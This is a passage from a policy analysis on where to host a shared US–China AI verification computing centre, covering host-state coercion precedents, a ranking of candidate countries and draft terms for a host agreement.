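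American law required SWIFT to hand over the data, while Belgium's privacy commission found that doing so had broken Belgian law. SWIFT had negotiated some limits, including the right of its own representatives to stop a search. It then built a third centre, in Switzerland, and from the start of 2010 messages within Europe no longer went to Virginia. That put them beyond the reach of a Treasury order, but the United States then negotiated a treaty with the European Union, and since August 2010 it has requested the data through European authorities.

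The next demand was that SWIFT cut off customers. In early 2012 a US Senate committee approved a bill that threatened SWIFT with sanctions over its Iranian customers. In March the EU, which had its own dispute with Iran over nuclear technology, banned financial messaging services for the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about thirty of them. Most returned in 2016 after a nuclear deal.

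When the United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, the EU used its blocking statute to forbid European companies to comply with them. SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. This is a discouraging precedent for the Dutch "nuclear option", because a company that fears American sanctions more than European fines will probably obey the Americans, whatever the host's law requires.

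The operator of a verification centre would be exposed in the same way if it had staff, bank accounts or copies of data in either rival's territory. China could put similar pressure on a company with factories or customers there. A secret order would be worse than an open one, because the operator could be copying test results or keys while telling both sides that nothing had changed. An intergovernmental organisation with its own staff would be harder to compel than a company, although governments could still put pressure on its employees through their families or passports. An order to the operator would also accomplish much less if opening a rack or exporting a file required a key from each rival, because the operator could not obey alone.

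### A Swiss firm with secret owners

Crypto AG, based near Zug in Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. Many customers chose it because it was Swiss, but the machines they bought let the two agencies read their diplomatic and military messages.

A rigged machine worked normally for the customer. It encrypted a message in one embassy, and a matching machine in another capital decrypted it correctly. The weakness was in the apparently random characters that the machine generated and mixed with the text. They contained patterns that the agencies could exploit but a customer was unlikely to find. Most of the company's employees didn't know about the weakness either, including Hans Bühler, a salesman whom Iran arrested in 1992 and held for nine months.

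The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018. The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published the full story in February 2020. In November 2020, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had later used that knowledge to read other countries' messages. The inquiry found that the service had not told the Swiss government until late 2019.

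The Crypto AG case is the most worrying of the precedents, because a host's ministers could promise in good faith to leave a verification centre alone while their own intelligence service helped somebody spy on it. Comparing results would not reveal the spying. When three clusters give the same answer, that is good evidence that the answer is right, but a leaking cluster would give the right answer too, just as Crypto AG's machines delivered the right message. Protection against leaks therefore has to come from the Prover controlling everything that leaves the room.

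Harack and colleagues warn that a host could also listen for signals coming out of the building. This would leave no trace. Metal walls and encryption reduce what the host could learn, but both rivals would still have to assume that someone was listening.

The Soviet Union and China never bought from Crypto AG because they distrusted Western equipment, whichever country made it. Chinese negotiators are unlikely to have become more trusting since 2020, so there would be no special reason to choose Swiss-made hardware for the third party's cluster.

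### The price of a Swiss watch

A state can put economic pressure on a host publicly, and over something unrelated to the favour it eventually seeks. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on many Swiss goods, compared with 15% on EU goods. Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss president that year, flew to Washington just before the tariff took effect and returned without a deal.

In early November a group of Swiss business leaders visited President Trump in the Oval Office, bringing a Rolex desk clock and an engraved gold bar. On 14 November, 14 weeks after the tariff took effect, the two governments announced that it would fall to 15%. In return, Swiss companies were to invest $200 billion in the United States, and Switzerland would lower its barriers to American products.

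The deal did not end the tariff dispute. The US Supreme Court struck down many of the president's tariffs in February 2026, and talks in June ended without a breakthrough. In July the United States imposed a new 12.5% tariff, saying Switzerland had done too little about forced labour. Le News' *America imposes new 12.5% tariff on Swiss goods* (2026) reports that it took effect overnight and that Swiss manufacturers complained of paying 2.5 percentage points more than their EU competitors. The head of Switzerland's economic secretariat expects American tariffs to outlast Trump, according to Swissinfo's *SECO chief says Trump-era tariffs are here to stay* (2026).

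Everything demanded in these negotiations was bigger than a delay at a data centre. Holding up a few visas or scheduling electrical maintenance for an inconvenient week would be a very small concession next to $200 billion of investment, and it might never appear in writing.

Switzerland could also resist. Its exports to the United States rose by more than 21% in the second quarter of 2026 despite a 10% tariff, so the threat of tariffs is not overwhelming. China can also apply pressure in the other direction. In August 2026 it agreed to abolish tariffs on 99.8% of Swiss exports after a transition, according to Swissinfo's *Deal reached to abolish nearly all tariffs on Swiss exports to China* (2026). Switzerland would risk losing that access if it interfered with the centre on Washington's behalf. Depending on both rivals is uncomfortable, but it is probably safer for the centre than depending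 on one, at least while both are watching.

### Chips that remain under American rules

American export rules still apply to advanced AI chips after they leave the United States, and to many chips made abroad with American technology. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop customers in restricted countries from renting, in a third country, chips they could not import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau runs export controls for the US Commerce Department.

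Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the main provisions:

- Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a licence, with an exception for American-owned users. The rule also restores licence requirements for three existing groups of countries, one of which includes China.
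- Anywhere in the world, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- This applies to later transfers and changes of use within a country, even if the person holding the chips had no part in the original sale.
- Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

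The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit allows about 760 of them. Three racks of 72 H100s each would use less than a third of the limit, but the same number of chips four times as powerful would exceed it.

It is unclear whether the rule would count a centre that checks a Chinese developer's model as providing computing "to or for" that developer. If it does, a second site might make things worse, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network. The rivals could keep the two sites unconnected, which would also improve security.

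A Chinese-owned cluster has a more immediate problem with licensing. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stated that advanced chips for entities headquartered in China need a licence wherever the chips are going. This would presumably cover American chips that China wanted to put in its own rack in Geneva. The same guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, but *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) points out that this applies only "until further notice".

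In November, the rule formally removed a set of controls on exporting model weights. Those controls would have made it harder for an American Prover to send its model to a neutral country.

These rules have changed too often for a ten-year institution to rely on them. In January 2025 the United States announced a worldwide licensing system for chips, and that May it stopped enforcing it. In January 2026 it began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The November rule tightened the controls again and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement by letter, as it did to Nvidia in April 2025 over a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market.

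Washington could hold up spare parts, replacement chips or controlled software updates, and describe the delay as ordinary paperwork. At the failure rate that Cankaya and colleagues estimate for large clusters, 216 chips would have about 38 unexpected hardware failures a year. Not every failure ruins a chip, so a store of a hundred spares, inspected and sealed at the start, would probably last several years, and a licence delay would be a slow way to stop the centre. Software is harder to stockpile because future security updates can't be bought in advance.

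### Could it run on other chips?

The small referee could avoid most of this because it does little calculation. Multiplying two tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, for example, takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, which an ordinary desktop processor can do in a few seconds. Such processors are far below the performance at which the AI chip rules begin. Anyone can buy them second-hand, and a Chinese one would work just as well.

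The referee could be three cheap computers, one with an American processor, one with a Chinese processor, and one that is fifteen years old and predates the dispute. All three would have to add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, as the Verde protocol requires. Someone would need to write software that does this for each type of processor, which looks like a modest engineering job.

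The larger cluster is more difficult. Re-running one minute of training from a run that used 10,000 chips would take at least 46 minutes on 216 chips of the same kind. On older chips a tenth as fast, it would take nearly eight hours, assuming the model fitted in their memory. That would be fine for an audit of last year's training, but much less acceptable if the centre had to check hundreds of segments before a developer could release a model.

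With Chinese AI chips, the cluster would not depend on American suppliers, but American law might still apply to it. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. A contractor in Geneva might therefore hesitate to service China's rack. A US promise to license everything the centre needs, including Chinese chips, would be more useful than looking for hardware that no American rule covers.

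### How much power would the host have?

A host could threaten to shut the centre down unless it received concessions. But Harack and colleagues expect hosting to give a country little power, especially if there are several sites. Whether they are right depends mostly on how long the rivals can wait if the centre shuts down.

Multiplying the daily cost of delay by the number of days until another site can take over gives a rough estimate of a host's bargaining power. For example, a developer might lose $20 million for every day a finished model sits unused. If the only approved site closes and a replacement takes a year to build and inspect, the delay costs $7.3 billion, and a small country could ask for a great deal to turn the power back on. If a second site can take over within three days, the cost falls to $60 million. In an audit of old records, a day's delay costs almost nothing, so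 the threat of a shutdown is weak even if there is only one site.

The claim therefore holds for the small referee and for routine audits, but it fails for a variant that Harack and colleagues also describe, in which every new model must pass a check at the neutral centre before use. It would fail even more clearly if the rivals moved much of their ordinary AI work to neutral territory.

Even then, a host could use its power only once or twice, because threatening two great powers at once is dangerous and the host would not get to host anything else afterward. In most of the cases above, the host wanted nothing from the institution.

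The greater danger is that one rival will use the host's power against the other. Its gain depends on what happens if the centre gives no verdict. If a model may go into use unless the centre objects in time, a Prover with something to hide benefits from delay. If the model must wait for approval, the Verifier can hold back a competitor by slowing the centre. The rivals could weaken both incentives by pausing the deadline for a fixed period during an outage, then sending the case to another site.

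Using several sites helps only if they don't share a weakness. Problems with visas, electricity or tariffs are specific to one country, so they would be unlikely to stop sites in Geneva and Singapore at the same time. But American sanctions or a change in the chip rules could stop both at once.

### What would the rivals notice?

| Means | What both rivals could see | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
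| Refusing or delaying visas | Engineers fail to arrive | Whether a rival asked for the delay |
| Frightening suppliers | Contracts end, accounts stop working | Private warnings, and who made the final decision |
| Ordering the operator to cooperate | Possibly nothing | The order and any copied data |
| Rigging or monitoring equipment | Possibly nothing for decades | The whole operation |
| Tariffs and trade deals | The tariff and the published terms | A favour agreed in conversation |
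| Withholding chip licences | Parts and updates arrive late | Whether the delay is deliberate |

Interruptions are easy to detect but hard to attribute, while theft of secrets may go undetected. A false verdict is harder to detect than an interruption but easier to detect than theft, because three separately trusted clusters should expose it unless someone has corrupted them all.

Records could help establish who was responsible for disruptions. If the centre logged every visa application, delivery and power cut and shared the log with both rivals, they could see patterns that no single incident would reveal. For example, Chinese engineers might wait 60 days for visas that Americans received in 10, or power cuts might cluster in the weeks before a sensitive result. With only a handful of incidents a year, such evidence would rarely be conclusive, but it could justify moving the next case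 elsewhere.

Secret orders and rigged equipment would not appear in any log, so the rivals can only plan for them. They would have to assume that the host, the operator and every supplier may be working for somebody else, and give none of them enough access to compromise the verification.

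## Which countries might both rivals accept?

Any host might end up serving another party's interests, but some countries have less reason to do so than others. Harack and colleagues ask only that the host not be strongly aligned with either rival. Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a country, so the evidence is indirect. It consists of the possible hosts' alliances and laws, and the places the two governments have chosen for their meetings.

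Because either rival can refuse a host, support from one does not make up for distrust from the other. Suppose American officials would rate their trust in one country at 9 out of 10 and Chinese officials would rate theirs at 3, while both would rate a second country at 5. The first country has the higher average, but the second is more likely to get the computer.

### Seven tests

1. Does the country belong to a rival's alliance or host its forces? Troops stationed nearby could reach the building quickly, and an ally may find itself in the same war.
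2. Has it joined sanctions against a great power? If so, it might do it again.
3. Do its intelligence services work closely with either rival's?
4. How much would it lose if one rival stopped trading with it or selling it chips?
5. Would its courts hold its own government to the host agreement?
6. Does it have enough electricity, and people who know how to run a data centre?
7. Has it hosted institutions shared by governments that distrust each other?

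Electricity supply hardly matters for a small cluster, because three racks of AI chips draw roughly half a megawatt, which any of the countries below could supply. It would matter a great deal if the rivals moved their ordinary AI work to neutral territory, since that could take gigawatts. A host's intelligence ties matter in either case, but outsiders can barely measure them. For example, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to foreign governments.

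### Neutral, non-aligned or useful

People call a country neutral for several reasons. One is formal neutrality, a legal status that Switzerland and Austria have. A formally neutral state stays out of other countries' wars, and the 1907 Hague Conventions forbid warring armies to move troops or munitions across its territory. But the law of neutrality does not forbid economic sanctions, and it has few rules for rivalries in peacetime.

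Non-alignment is a policy of staying out of the great powers' military blocs, and a government can change it at any time. Singapore, Malaysia, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 states that dates from the Cold War. Membership rules out very little in practice. Qatar, for example, hosts the largest American base in the Middle East.

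A country can also be acceptable because both sides find it useful, for its port, its money or its discreet hotels. This usefulness may protect a host better than a legal status that neither rival cares much about. But a country that is useful to China may depend on the United States for its defence, and that dependence would probably determine what it did in a crisis.

### Where the United States and China meet

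The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their trade negotiators began in Geneva too, a year later, and then moved around:

| Date | Place | Host's military tie to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Geneva | None |
| June 2025 | London | NATO ally |
| July 2025 | Stockholm | NATO ally |
| September 2025 | Madrid | NATO ally |
| October 2025 | Kuala Lumpur | No alliance |
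| March 2026 | Paris | NATO ally |
| May 2026 | South Korea | Treaty ally |
| September 2026 | New York | The United States itself |

Five of the seven rounds of talks held outside the United States took place in countries allied with it, so China evidently doesn't insist on neutral ground for a meeting. This is weaker evidence about where China would accept a verification computer, because the computer would keep a model's weights in the host country, while negotiators take their secrets home.

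The New York round included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok quote Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). Sun thinks such a system could work without strategic trust because both sides need only admit to shared vulnerabilities. Lim and Kok also recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

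Days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up the incident channel. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the agreement and another round of the AI dialogue in November. Before that round, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

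Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is unclear whether the officials responsible for the AI dialogue met separately. None of the announced agreements lets either side check the other's claims, and the two governments don't need a host country to talk directly.

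Recent meetings between the US and China are a little discouraging for would-be hosts. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders met that year in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen and were due to meet in Miami in December, and that their new Board of Trade first met by video. As relations warmed, the two governments stopped needing third countries to host their meetings. For the same reason, they might prefer to put verification equipment in each other's data centres.

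On 15 November 2026 ten governments, including possible hosts, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains as part of an American initiative called Pax Silica. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists them as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The declaration doesn't mention China, but it covers economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers, and one of its five working groups will deal with technology security. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes competition with China as the background.

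A Chinese negotiator would have an obvious objection to a host that had promised the United States to help secure this particular technology, even though signing does not amount to joining an alliance and some governments probably signed mainly to keep access to American chips. Switzerland, Austria and Kazakhstan did not sign.

### Switzerland

Switzerland has the best record as a host. It has no foreign bases, offers strong and familiar legal guarantees, and is the only main candidate where the United States and China have held AI or trade talks since 2024. It also has people who can run the machines without American cloud companies, since its public supercomputing centre in Lugano operates more than 10,000 Nvidia AI chips. People working on the subject still meet regularly in Geneva. Brookings' *From Geneva*, recorded there at a UN conference on AI and security, is a conversation with a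 participant in a seven-year unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI.

The main obstacle to using Switzerland is that it might take sides in a war. On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Swiss government decided to adopt the European Union's sanctions. That August, Russia refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, a service the Swiss have provided for many governments that had broken off relations with each other. The Russian foreign ministry said Switzerland had lost its neutral status and could not act as an intermediary or a representative.

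The American and Russian officials who oversaw the New START nuclear treaty had usually met in Geneva. They arranged to meet in Cairo in November 2022 instead, apparently because of Switzerland's sanctions on Russia, and then Russia called the meeting off. This is a close precedent, since a verification body apparently lost its usual meeting place because of the host's actions in an unrelated dispute.

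Some Swiss politicians wanted to prevent a repeat with a popular initiative that would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution and barred sanctions on countries at war. It would still have allowed UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. On 27 September 2026, 70.1% of voters and every canton rejected it, according to Le News' *Swiss voters decisively reject initiatives on neutrality and food security* (2026).

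The result matters more to China than to the United States. China can veto UN sanctions, so the initiative would have made it very hard for Switzerland to impose sanctions of its own on China during a war over Taiwan. Because voters rejected it, Switzerland can still do so. Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported that the foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said the country would remain neutral and continue to decide on sanctions case by case. Xinhua is the Chinese government's news agency, so the lack of criticism in its report is mildly reassuring.

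Switzerland has also been more cautious towards China than towards Russia. It did not join the EU's 2021 sanctions on Chinese officials over abuses in Xinjiang, and it has had a free trade agreement with China since 2014. This suggests that Beijing could accept a Swiss site in ordinary times. But Beijing would want to know what would happen to the computer if Switzerland joined sanctions against China, and the Swiss government can't answer that by citing its neutrality.

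### Austria

Austria became neutral in 1955, when the Soviet Union and the Western powers ended their occupation. Its constitution forbids it to join military alliances or allow foreign bases. Vienna's advantage over Geneva is its experience with verification. It hosts both the nuclear-test data centre and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and keeps what it learns confidential. The United States, China and Russia all belong to the agency. The IAEA's files are less tempting than an advanced AI model, but they are much closer in sensitivity to the larger cluster's secrets than the earthquake data that the test-ban organisation shares with everyone.

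The main obstacle to hosting in Austria is its membership of the European Union, which it joined in 1995. EU sanctions need the agreement of every member, so Austria could in theory block sanctions on China. Once they passed, it would have to apply them, whereas Switzerland could still refuse. The EU has already put Chinese companies on its sanctions lists for supplying Russia. Austria would therefore have trouble guaranteeing that no future EU measure would stop anyone from servicing a Chinese-owned cluster.

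Spying is the other worry. Austrian law has traditionally punished espionage only when it harms Austria, which helped make Vienna a favourite city for foreign agents. In 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted calls between the IAEA's director and Iranian diplomats. In 2024 Austrian police arrested a former intelligence officer on suspicion of passing information to Russia. Both rivals would be wary of spying in Vienna, but both have kept large missions there for decades and presumably know how to work under that risk.

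### Singapore

Singapore is probably the most competent candidate. Its courts are efficient and trusted in commercial disputes. Its data centres have a capacity of more than 1,400 megawatts, nearly 3,000 times what three racks would need. It houses the secretariat of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, to which both rivals belong. In 2018 it hosted the first summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un, and in 2025 a conference there produced a list of AI safety research priorities that both American and Chinese scientists supported.

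Ownership of Singapore's data centres is unusually balanced. In 2023 the government awarded about 80 megawatts of new capacity to four bidders: the American companies Microsoft and Equinix, the Chinese company GDS, and a partnership between AirTrunk, an Australian company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Companies from both the United States and China therefore have experience of running machines there under the same rules. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes both governments as increasingly seeking AI partners in Southeast Asia, so neither would want to offend Singapore lightly.

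The main obstacle is Singapore's military relationship with the United States. American ships and aircraft have used its bases since 1990 under an agreement that was renewed in 2019 and runs to 2035, though Singapore isn't a treaty ally. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, described Singapore as helping Western agencies tap undersea cables. In 2022 it was the only Southeast Asian country to impose its own sanctions on Russia, and it then signed the supply-chain declaration. Each of these has an innocent explanation for a small trading state, but together they would give China plenty to object to.

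American officials, for their part, suspect that restricted chips reach China through Singapore. The chip rule of November 2026 covers Singapore even though it signed the declaration four days before the rule took effect. One rival's trust in a host can therefore be weak even when the other rival considers it excessive.

### The United Arab Emirates and Qatar

The Gulf states of Qatar and the UAE have plenty of money and energy, and both regularly mediate between adversaries. Qatar hosted the negotiations between the United States and the Taliban. The UAE has arranged prisoner exchanges between Russia and Ukraine, and in January 2026 Abu Dhabi hosted talks between those two countries and the United States. The UAE didn't join the sanctions on Russia. Its planned five-gigawatt AI campus would also have room for the ambitious version of neutral hosting.

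A neutral operator would be hard to find in the UAE or Qatar. Khazna, a state-linked company, has said it holds about 70% of the UAE's data centre market. Its affiliate G42 is building the first gigawatt of the new campus, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. When the US Commerce Department announced the campus in May 2025, it said that American companies would operate the data centres. G42 had earlier sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed Huawei equipment to keep American partners. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser. In Qatar, Microsoft and Google both run cloud centres.

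A verification centre in the Gulf could have its own building and staff, but it would rely on engineers and suppliers whose biggest customers are American. The UAE and Qatar also host American forces, and both signed the supply-chain declaration. China buys a lot of Gulf oil and gas and has good relations with both governments, but it seems to have little reason to send its best models there.

Physical danger in the Gulf may be a worse problem than the American bases there, because a verification computer has to stay untouched for years. Iran fired missiles at the American base in Qatar in June 2025, and that September Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha while Qatar was mediating between the two sides. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

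### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan has already hosted something rather like a verification centre, a nuclear fuel reserve that an international organisation owns and rival powers helped to set up. The reserve was meant to discourage countries from enriching their own uranium, since the same equipment can make material for bombs. A country whose supplier cut it off for political reasons could buy fuel from the reserve if it accepted inspections and met other conditions.

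The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments contributed another $100 million. The United States, the EU, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed, and the IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010. Kazakhstan offered a site at the Ulba metallurgical plant in the east of the country. In 1994 the United States had secretly flown about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium out of the plant with the Kazakh government's help.

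Kazakhstan has no coast on the open sea, so the IAEA needed transit agreements as well as a host agreement to move the fuel. It signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015, the host agreement with Kazakhstan that August, and a transit agreement with China in 2017. The bank opened in August 2017. The first fuel, from the French company Orano, crossed Russia by train and arrived in October 2019. A delivery from Kazakhstan's state company completed the stock of 90 tonnes that December, thirteen years after the original offer.

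This precedent is encouraging because American donors put money into a site between Russia and China, both neighbours made written promises about access, and with two routes, neither could trap the fuel alone. A Chinese state company is even the plant's partner in a separate fuel business. But unlike AI chips, uranium in a steel cylinder contains no secret information, and inspectors can weigh and sample it after a break-in.

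Kazakhstan's main drawbacks are its location and its alliance with Russia. It belongs to a Russian-led military pact, which sent troops in January 2022 to help the president put down unrest. During the same crisis, the government shut off the internet across the country for days. Most of Kazakhstan's international data traffic passes through Russia, and Kazakhstan's courts are weak, apart from a special commercial court in Astana that uses English law. The country has been careful to keep good relations with the West and never recognised Russia's annexations in Ukraine, but an American developer would be very unlikely to agree to send its weights there. Kazakhstan would be a more plausible host for a small referee or a store of commitments.

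### Malaysia, India and Brazil

Malaysia looks like the best remaining option. It hosted one of the trade rounds, and both powers have a stake in its data centres. In 2024 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle announced investments of about $17 billion, and ByteDance about $2 billion. But in October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that committed it to match some American economic restrictions, and the new chip rule treats it as a place from which technology leaks to China. India has engineers and a long tradition of non-alignment, but its soldiers fought China's on their shared border in 2020, and it signed the supply-chain declaration. Brazil is far from any likely war and gets most of its electricity from renewable sources. But it belongs to the BRICS group with China and Russia, which may bother Washington, and it has hosted few institutions of this kind.

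### If each side named its own hosts

The rivals could also each choose a country instead of agreeing on one. The Korean War armistice of 1953 took this approach. It banned both sides from bringing in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons, and created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both communist states. All four counted as neutral because the armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not taken part in the fighting.

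North Korea and China first wanted the Soviet Union on the commission, but the UN Command refused. The two sides settled on four members, with no chairman to break a tie. Inspection teams went to five ports of entry in the North and five in the South.

The inspections in Korea went badly. The Swiss and Swedes complained that the North hid imports by sending them along other routes and that the Poles and Czechoslovaks blocked proper investigations. In the South, crowds demonstrated against the communist inspectors, whom the government regarded as spies. The UN Command ended the inspections in the South in June 1956, and the teams in the North left as well. A year later, the Command announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and in 1958 the United States brought nuclear weapons into South Korea.

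The commission never formally closed. North Korea forced out the Czechoslovak delegation in 1993, after Czechoslovakia split, and the Polish delegation in 1995. Swiss and Swedish officers still work at the border, and Poland still takes part from a distance. Sweden has since joined NATO but remains neutral by the armistice's definition.

If each rival chose one country to host a verification computer, tied votes would be less of a problem than they were in Korea, but access would be just as awkward. The inspectors in Korea had to judge what they had seen, whereas computers in, say, Singapore and Kazakhstan would rarely disagree about a calculation. For both sites to check an American model, however, its weights would have to go to the country that China had chosen. If each rival's models went only to its own chosen host, the other would suspect that the checks were lenient.

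The method could work for the parts of the system that hold few secrets. Each side's host could keep a full set of commitments and run a small referee. For the larger cluster, the rivals could borrow a procedure from arbitration. Both sides would receive the same list of countries, strike out the ones they can't accept and rank the rest. This would find the country they dislike least, and neither side would have to praise it.

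A better model is the separate commission that the Korean armistice set up to deal with prisoners who refused to go home. It had the same four members plus India, which chaired it, supplied the guards and could break a tie. Both sides complained bitterly about India, and the prisoners' fate remained in dispute, but the commission could make decisions and finished its work in about six months.

### A ranking

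For a larger cluster shared by the United States and China, the order is probably this:

| | Country | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switzerland | Growing trade with China | Might join sanctions in a war |
| 2 | Austria | Russian and other spies in Vienna | Has to apply EU sanctions |
| 3 | Singapore | Chips leaking to China | American forces, supply-chain declaration |
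| 4 | UAE | Past links with Chinese technology companies | American forces and data centre operators |
| 5 | Kazakhstan | Alliance with Russia, border with China | Few |
| 6 | Qatar | Exposure to attack | Largest American base in the region |

Switzerland would probably still rank first if any one of the seven tests were left out, because its main weakness appears only in a war that would threaten the whole agreement anyway. Austria and Singapore are nearly tied, and their order would reverse for anyone who gives technical skill more weight than foreign forces. The UAE and Kazakhstan are also hard to rank against each other, since the UAE would displease China and Kazakhstan would displease the United States. A public statement from China or the United States about a host it would accept should count for more than the whole table.

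The ranking is different for a second site. Austria shares many of Switzerland's weaknesses, including exposure to the same European crises, while Singapore's are mostly different. Sites in Geneva and Singapore would therefore be more robust than sites in Geneva and Vienna.

If Russia were also a party, Switzerland, Austria and Singapore would be less acceptable, though perhaps not ruled out, because Russia put all three on its official list of unfriendly states in 2022. Russian negotiators still came to Geneva in February 2026 for talks with Ukraine and the United States, even though Russia rejects Swiss neutrality, but that doesn't show that Russia would keep a model in Switzerland. The UAE would probably rank first and Kazakhstan second, but China would still dislike the American presence in the UAE, and the United States would still dislike Kazakhstan's alliance with Russia. With three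 powers able to veto a site, using several sites chosen by different parties seems more realistic than finding one that everyone trusts.

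## What would a host agreement have to say, including about war and withdrawal?

No government has published a host agreement for a verification computer, so the terms below are illustrative. Suppose the United States and China agree to put the larger cluster, which re-runs parts of training and tests whole models, in Switzerland. Most of the wording could come from existing treaties. New terms would be needed mainly because two owners who distrust each other would share one building.

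### Owners and visitors

The United States and China would create a small international organisation, the centre, which would own the building, the generators, the cooling plant and the cables between rooms. The United States, China and a third party would each own one of the three clusters. Immunity would cover everything in the building, whoever owned it, just as the Global Fund's agreement with Switzerland covers property that the Fund uses but does not own. The five exceptions to immunity in that agreement would not apply to the equipment.

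Both rivals would sign the host agreement alongside the centre and Switzerland. Either could then bring a claim against the host without the other's permission, a right Libya did not have at Camp Zeist.

Swiss officials could enter only if a duty officer from each rival agreed, whereas the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg requires the consent of a single representative. Harack and colleagues describe the drawback of joint consent for digital keys that unlock AI chips. If every key holder must agree, each has a veto, and destroying one key can stop the whole system.

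The centre's own engineers would therefore come under a different rule. Any engineer on an agreed list could enter at scheduled times with a guard from each side. A rival that objected to a particular engineer would have two days to explain why to a neutral director, who could overrule the objection. If the rivals couldn't agree on a director, an outsider would appoint one, as happens with judges at the Iran–US tribunal.

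In a fire, automatic suppression would come first. Firefighters could enter without consent only if they couldn't reach the duty officers in time, a rule adapted from Camp Zeist. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, firefighting added to the damage after drones hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026. After any emergency entry, the centre would treat the chips in that room as compromised and replace them, to avoid disputes over what firefighters had touched.

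### Data, results and staff

The definition of protected data would be based on the International Committee of the Red Cross's agreement with Luxembourg, but would also explicitly cover model weights, tests and encryption keys. That agreement protects a single organization from its host state, whereas the Prover and the Verifier also need protection from each other. Data could therefore be released only with the consent of the side it belongs to, which is the Prover for its models and the Verifier for its tests.

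The agreement would need a rule about results, which the data embassy lacks because backups don't produce any. The centre would report only narrow facts, such as whether a segment of training matched its commitment, and would send each result to both rivals at the same time. Governments would decide what the results meant, as they do with those from the nuclear-test data centre in Vienna. Switzerland would not receive the results, because early knowledge of a failed test would greatly help a government negotiating over tariffs. Swiss courts could not order the centre to withhold or explain a result.

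The visa clause would need a deadline, because the general promise in the UN's 1947 agreement with the United States did not stop Washington from refusing Yasser Arafat a visa. Each rival could submit 60 names a year, and Switzerland would have 30 days to object to any of them. Anyone it did not object to in that time would automatically get a two-year visa. Switzerland could refuse individuals, but it could not reduce either side's resident staff below an agreed minimum.

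Staff would have immunity for official acts. The rivals' guards would form a separate category, and every weapon would be registered, as at Camp Zeist. The director could remove anyone from the building immediately, and that person's government would replace them with staff already in the country. This is meant to avoid a stoppage like the one that followed the assault at the Iran–US tribunal.

### Power, parts and inspections

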